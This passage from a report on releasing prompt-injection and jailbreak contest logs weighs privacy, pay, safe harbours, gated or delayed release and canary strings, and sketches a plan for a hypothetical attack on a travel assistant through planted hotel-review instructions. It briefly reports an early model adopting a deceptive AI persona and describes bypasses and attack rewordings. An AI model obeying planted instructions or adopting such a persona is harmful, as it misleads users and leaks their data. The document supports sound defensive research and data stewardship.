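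Organisers also need a legal basis for publishing personal data. One option is consent, which has to be specific and informed. A notice that mentions only research is a poor basis for putting someone's prompts on the open web. Participants can also withdraw consent at any time, even if they granted an irrevocable licence to their writing, because that licence does not cover their personal data. Organisers may instead rely on a legitimate interest in research, but they have to weigh it against participants' interests, and participants can object. Third parties named in prompts have not consented, so organisers need another basis for publishing their details.

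The GDPR also gives participants a right to erasure, but this right is much weaker once a log is public. The organiser can delete a row from its own copy and must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data that the person wants it removed, but it usually has no list of everyone who downloaded a free file. It may also be able to refuse a request if deletion would seriously impair research.

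The organisers published the SaTML log under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute it. Damianakis and Psounis have since copied it into PICorpus. A participant who wanted a prompt removed would have to find each copy and contact its holder, and deletion would not undo any training that a company had already done with the prompt.

The right to remove data is therefore most useful before publication. An organiser could show participants their own rows when the contest ends and give them a few weeks to remove any they regret. Some people would delete their failed attempts, which would slightly distort the data, so the organiser should publish the number of rows removed at each level.

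### Credit, pay and a say over reuse

Participants differ in whether they want to be named, so organisers should let them choose. The *LLMail-Inject* organisers invited the winners to co-present at a conference and made them co-authors on the paper. Most winners gave Microsoft their real names, but the top scorer used only an online handle.

When the log is public, a winner who accepts credit may make it easy for readers to find the team's code and, through it, the attempts of teammates who wanted to stay anonymous. Organisers should explain this before asking winners whether they want credit. They could also give a credited team a separate code for its winning attacks, so that readers could not use it to find the team's other attempts.

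Challenges usually pay participants through prizes. The first phase of *LLMail-Inject* offered $10,000 and drew 370,724 submissions from 621 people. That is about $16 per person or 2.7 cents per submission, but all of it went to the top four teams. Anthropic spent at least $1.54 per conversation on the workers who produced its 2022 log, and it paid them for taking part, not only for winning. The per-conversation and per-submission figures aren't equivalent, because a conversation takes longer than a submission that a script may have sent.

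Prizes make sense if the organiser mainly wants a few excellent attacks. They are harder to defend as the only payment when the organiser also wants failed attacks, since most of those come from people who win nothing. Paying for each attempt would be a mistake because it would encourage junk submissions. A modest fixed payment for anyone who makes a serious effort on several levels would be fairer, although it would cost more and require a way to detect fake accounts.

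Many volunteers are happy to work unpaid if the result is a public resource, which is partly why some object to closed logs. An organiser that plans to sell tests or train a commercial product on the attacks has a stronger obligation to pay participants, or at least to make its plans clear before they enter. Saying that the attacks will be used for "research purposes" is too vague, because a participant might be glad to help a university study prompt injection but not want to improve an attack tool that a company sells.

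Participants can reasonably expect to know who will receive their logs, whether the logs will be public, and whether anyone may use them commercially. An organiser that later wants to do something outside those terms should ask for their consent again. Once a log is public, though, participants can't realistically control every later use of it.

### Protection from bans and lawsuits

Participants have permission to attack the target within a challenge, but that permission may not protect them if they try the same attack on the ordinary product, even out of curiosity. Microsoft told *LLMail-Inject* participants that their techniques might work on real systems and encouraged them to enter its Zero Day Quest, a separate bug-hunting contest where they could legitimately continue under different rules.

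*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that safety researchers need to run, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. The paper proposes that companies make two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and independent reviewers help decide who qualifies.

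Companies have made more progress on the first commitment than on the second. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise that AI companies can adopt to treat good-faith testing of their systems as authorised. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that account suspensions remain a problem.

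A published log adds to the risk because it preserves attacks that a company could search for in its own records. The company could then ban the accounts that sent them, including those of people who were only practising. HackAPrompt's participants were especially exposed because they used their own OpenAI accounts. OpenAI was a sponsor and had little reason to punish them, but HackAPrompt's playground notice did not promise that OpenAI wouldn't.

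Organisers can deal with most of this in the contest rules. Before anyone enters, organisers should get each sponsor to promise in writing that it won't use the log, even after publication, to suspend accounts or sue participants for attempts made within the rules. The promise can't bind companies outside the challenge, or stop an employer from questioning a participant about trying to get hateful text from a chatbot during work hours.

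Anonymous participants also need a way to rely on the promise without revealing their identity to everyone. The organiser could privately give each of them a signed receipt for their code. Someone accused over a logged attempt could then show the company that the attempt was part of the challenge.

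## Can a partial release keep most of the benefit?

Promises from sponsors can protect participants from bans, but they can't stop a stranger from copying an attack or working out who wrote it. To reduce those risks, an organiser has to limit what it publishes, when it publishes it, or who receives it. Each limit makes the release less useful to researchers, and some protect people much less than they appear to.

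### Publication can't be undone

An organiser can always release more logs later, but it can't delete copies that other people have made. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened to two collections of images of people, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, after their creators withdrew them in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from a torrent site and the Internet Archive. Five datasets containing its images and 20 code repositories with models trained on it were also still online. The original DukeMTMC files seemed to have disappeared, but two derived datasets still contained images from them.

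Researchers also kept using the images. Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the papers citing each collection and found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020, counting derivatives of each. If the samples were typical, the totals for that year were about 270 and 370. The creators had not clearly told people to stop. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests displaying a clear notice where the dataset used to be. This would help researchers who want to follow the rules, but it would not deter someone looking for attacks.

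A text log is even easier to copy than a collection of images, so an organiser that is unsure about part of a log should leave that part out at first.

### Waiting for a fix

Delaying the release makes it less likely that somebody will use a logged attack on a live product, and researchers still get the data eventually. People who find software flaws have long used a similar approach, often giving the maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles reports of flaws, normally allows 45. The deadline applies even if the maker has not finished the repair, because otherwise a slow company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

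The custom of disclosing software vulnerabilities after 90 days works because the software maker can usually write a patch in that time and outsiders can check it. For a prompt injection, the same deadline would encourage companies to block only the exact text in the log.

A company arguably shouldn't fix every bypass. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris's account of the bypass that led to Claude Fable 5's suspension in June 2026. The model refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair the code when the researchers asked. Moussouris argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. An organiser that had promised to publish only after a fix might never have been able to publish.

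Organisers therefore need a testable definition of "fixed". For example, they could write five rewordings of an attack, run all six versions ten times each on the current product, and call the attack fixed if all 60 runs fail. If the six versions still succeeded 5% of the time on average, organisers would wrongly call the attack fixed at most 4.6% of the time (0.95^60).

Attacks have to be reworded carefully, because a small change in style can break them. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who rewrote attacks to look less like privileged text, such as a model's own reasoning. The meaning stayed the same for a human reader, but the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If an organiser's rewordings all broke the attack like this, their failures would be weak evidence that the product is secure.

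At the deadline, the organiser could publish the attacks that no longer work, along with the number that still work on each product. Companies would still be under some pressure to improve, but attackers would have no working attacks to copy. Because attacks transfer between models, the organiser should test them on other companies' products too. This approach works less well for downloadable models, because old copies stay in use.

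If an organiser waits to release the log until the company retires the model, nobody can replay the attacks on their original target. An organiser that plans to wait should rerun the attacks several times while the model is still available and include the results in the log.

### Restricting who can download the log

Gated access keeps out web crawlers and casual visitors. It also gives the organiser a list of recipients to contact if a participant later wants a row removed. The main drawback is that students, independent researchers and small companies may find it hard to prove they are trustworthy.

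Many access restrictions are easy to get past. To download *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, a Hugging Face collection that includes adversarial prompts, people have to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions. For *GuidedBench*, a set of 200 jailbreak test cases, they also have to describe briefly how they plan to use it, but an attacker can make up an answer in a minute.

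Even gates like these are uncommon. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen collections of requests for malicious code, most of which are free to download. One exception is MOCHA, whose test prompts are behind a gate and whose 10,084 training prompts are available only on request. The training prompts are probably more useful to defenders, since training on them raised models' refusal rates by up to 32.4% on outside tests.

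There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone copying a gated attack dataset into an open collection. That is only slightly reassuring, because few attack datasets are gated and such copying is hard to notice.

Evidence about licences is more worrying, because their terms are often ignored or dropped. MS-Celeb-1M's licence prohibited distributing the dataset or its derivatives, but people did so anyway. The licence also allowed only non-commercial research, but of the 21 repositories Peng and colleagues found offering models trained on the images, only three included that restriction. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that restrictive terms disappeared in 35.5% of the cases they traced from an AI model to an application using it. A gate should work better than a licence alone, because recipients have at least identified themselves.

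*DIPBox* (2026) compared eight brain-tumour datasets on Hugging Face to look for copying. Several shared identical samples, but none of the datasets with permissive or unspecified licences mentioned an earlier source. Of the two with strict licences, one shared nothing with the rest, and the other may have copied an existing dataset. Copying was more common among the permissive datasets, but eight datasets are too few to show that strict terms prevent it.

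PICorpus, the large collection of prompt injections, is the best evidence that restrictions have some effect. Damianakis and Psounis included only datasets that anyone could download under the permissive MIT licence, so they would have left out a gated log. Gating a log can therefore keep its attacks out of at least some of the collections that spread attacks furthest.

Gated access also becomes less reliable as more people receive the log. If each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 9.5% with 20 recipients and 63% with 200. An organiser could add a few different invented attacks to each recipient's copy to help trace a leak, but tracing a leak wouldn't reverse it. Gated access for many recipients therefore suits material the organiser expects to publish eventually, but is a poor way to protect answers about weapons.

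### Removing replies and dangerous topics

Removing the model's replies keeps dangerous answers out of the log, but it also prevents researchers from checking the judge's verdicts. In most prompt-injection games, removing the replies would discard useful data for almost no safety benefit.

In a jailbreak log, an organiser could replace each reply with its length, whether the model refused, and the judge's score on each criterion. Researchers could then see how the results change with a stricter threshold, though they would still have to trust the scores.

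Removing only the rows on dangerous topics preserves more of the log, but it depends on finding them all. If a log has 5,000 dangerous rows and a filter catches 99%, 50 remain in the public file. A contest with a separate weapons track makes this easier, because the organiser can withhold the whole track and spend its time checking the others for dangerous rows.

An organiser could also keep each attack but replace the harmful request with a placeholder. Damianakis and Psounis do this for some of PICorpus to study how people construct attacks. The redacted attacks are useful for that purpose, but redaction offers little security because an attacker can fill in a new request.

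### Publishing statistics without the attacks

Some organisers publish only a description of the techniques and the overall results. This prevents direct copying, but it leaves researchers with nothing to replay or use as training data.

Releasing only a list of techniques could still be harmful. GPT-5.4 used a list drawn from the *LLMail-Inject* log to write attacks that worked on newer models, though it is unknown how much the list helped.

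A better compromise is to publish one row for every attempt, including failures, but leave out the text. *LLMail-Inject* records the level, model, defence, team and stages completed for each attempt. The organisers also used a language model to label the strategy in about 130,000 prompts as direct instruction, obfuscation or social engineering, and released the labels. They checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 198.

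With only those columns, a researcher could calculate how many teams beat each defence, how many attempts they needed, and which strategies worked best against it. An attacker would learn which defences are weakest but would have no attack to copy. The organisers released the text as well, so it's unclear how much researchers would accomplish without it.

0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting AI flaws, uses a similar division. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes a weekly dataset with general information about each finding, such as the type of flaw and the affected model. Only a vetted subset includes the prompts and the model's responses. However, the dataset consists of reports of successful attacks, so it can't replace a log that includes failures.

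### When privacy conflicts with fair testing

Removing participant codes makes people harder to identify, but it also makes detectors harder to test fairly. Participants often write many versions of the same attack. If a researcher randomly puts 80% of a log's rows in the training set and the rest in the test set, a group of ten near-copies has an 89% chance of ending up in both (1 − 0.8^10 − 0.2^10). Splitting the data by team, as the *LLMail-Inject* organisers recommend, largely prevents this, but researchers need to know which rows belong to the same team.

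The copy of the *LLMail-Inject* attacks in PICorpus has ten fields per record, none of which is a team code or a time. This is good for participants' privacy, but anyone who trains a detector on the copy has to go back to the original log to separate the teams. PICorpus removes exact duplicates but leaves the near-copies in place.

An organiser can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the split instead of the codes. With 300 participants, it could randomly assign each person to one of five groups and include only the group number in the log. Researchers could train on four groups and test on the fifth, while the group number would narrow each row only to 60 people. Participants sometimes copy each other, so researchers should also search for near-copies across groups.

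Group numbers alone don't show how people adapt after a failure. To show this, the organiser could give each participant a new random code on every level and number their attempts in order, without exact times. Researchers could then count how many attempts a person needed to beat a level. Someone who recognised a participant on one level could not use the code to find that person's attempts on other levels, but distinctive wording could still link them if the organiser published the text.

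This arrangement would prevent researchers from studying how people develop an attack on one level and reuse it on another. Organisers could provide a single code across all levels to researchers who apply, since applicants would be a much smaller audience than the public.

### Testing against hidden attacks

An organiser can also offer a hosted test, as Dziemian and colleagues do for Gray Swan's full benchmark. Developers submit a defence and receive a score without seeing the attacks, so they may not learn why the defence failed.

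Hosted tests are most secure for small detectors, because a developer can send the program to the organiser and the attacks never leave the organiser's computers. Large commercial models run on their makers' computers, so the organiser has to send the attacks there. Even without seeing the attacks, a developer could submit hundreds of slightly different versions of a detector and keep whichever scored best. Limiting the number of tests and rounding the scores would make this harder. Someone also has to pay to keep the service running, whereas a public file can outlast the organisation that made it.

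Publishing part of the log gives researchers some examples and keeps the rest available as a test. There is good evidence that developers need to keep test data out of training. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to the web text they used to train small language models. A single copy reduced the models' prediction error on the test below the team's estimate for training on unlimited data that excluded the test. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and attacks differ from mathematics problems, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for an attack log.

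The organiser should pick participants at random and hold back all their attacks, which also keeps most near-copies in the same part. If the organiser instead published only the weak attacks, which may seem safer, a lower score on the hidden part could just mean that the hidden attacks were harder.

### Marker strings

A marker string is a distinctive sequence of characters that an organiser puts in a dataset so that AI developers can find the data and exclude it from training. It barely inconveniences researchers, but it doesn't make the log any less useful to attackers.

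*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that marker strings work only if developers know about them and respect them. *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that several leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, could reproduce the marker from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. It also says that Google doesn't filter by these strings and uses other methods to remove test data. The models' ability to reproduce the marker suggests that their developers failed to exclude every document containing it. It doesn't prove that the models trained on BIG-bench, because they may have learned the marker from blog posts or other benchmarks.

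Another reason to use markers is that models trained on the log may imitate the bad behaviour in it. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of an early version of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because it had trained on published transcripts from an experiment on deception. Extra training removed most but not all of this behaviour, and Anthropic said it would add marker strings to the transcripts it published. An attack log with thousands of conversations in which an assistant misbehaves could have a similar effect. The organiser should put the marker in every record, because people who copy individual rows will lose a marker that appears only at the top of the file.

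### An example of a release plan

In a hypothetical challenge, 300 people make 100,000 attempts to hijack an AI travel assistant in public use. They plant instructions in hotel reviews to make the assistant send a fictional traveller's itinerary to the wrong address, and 2,000 attempts succeed. The organiser randomly divides the participants into five groups of 60 and reserves one group's attacks for a hosted test. The table shows what the organiser could do with the log, and how the plan would change if the model were retired or if the participants were instead seeking answers about weapons.

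| Field | Assistant still in use | Retired model | Weapons questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, software and defence settings | At once | At once | At once, without the questions or the judge's model answers |
| Outcome, stages completed, defence and strategy label for every attempt | At once | At once | At once |
| Text of failed attempts | 5,000 at once, most of the rest after a year | At once, unless they work on current models | On application |
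| Text of successful attacks | On application, then public after a year if fixed | At once, unless they work on current models | On application |
| Model replies and actions | With the matching attack text | With the matching attack text | Never, except plain refusals |
| Group number, separate code for each level, order of attempts | At once | At once | At once |
| One code across all levels, exact times | On application | On application | Never |
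| Names, accounts and personal details in prompts | Never | Never | Never |

The failed attempts need checking because a good attack can fail by chance. The organiser chooses 5,000 of them from the four public groups, leaving out any that made the assistant take an unauthorised action, since an attacker might need to change only the address. It then runs each one five more times and removes any that work. If one in 1,000 were an attack that works half the time, the sample would start with about five. Each would have a 3% chance of failing all five reruns, so probably none would remain. The organiser should publish how many it removed.

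The four public groups produced about 1,600 of the successful attacks. Suppose the organiser reruns each of these attacks ten times and 500 work at least twice. The organiser can publish the other 1,100, which are mostly lucky successes, after a year. It applies the 60-run test for a fix to each of the 500 before publishing it, which takes at most 30,000 runs in total.

If 350 pass, the organiser publishes them too, keeps the other 150 available only on application, and tests those again the following year. It also withholds failed attempts that closely resemble the 150. The organiser can apply the same rules to the attacks reserved for the hosted test once a new contest has supplied replacements.

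On the first day, anybody could recompute the success rates, compare how much effort each defence required, and study the wording of 5,000 failed attacks. A developer could also submit a detector to the hosted test. The people who would lose most are those who want to train a detector on successful attacks but can't get approval, because they would have to wait a year. To limit unfair refusals, the organiser should have people with no stake in the assistant decide on applications, and should publish how many are rejected.

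If the model were retired, the organiser could release most of the text as soon as it had replayed the attacks on current products. It would have to treat any that worked like attacks on the live assistant. The rules for participant codes and times would stay the same, because retiring a model doesn't make participants harder to identify.

For weapons questions, waiting a year would help very little, because a correct answer would still be just as dangerous then. Even approved researchers should read the prompts only on the organiser's computers, after an expert has removed technical details that participants supplied. The organiser should also admit very few researchers. With five researchers and the same 0.5% chance of a leak from each, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 2.5%. The public file would contain no attack text and no replies except refusals, so outsiders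 could check the organiser's arithmetic but not whether its judge's verdicts were right.
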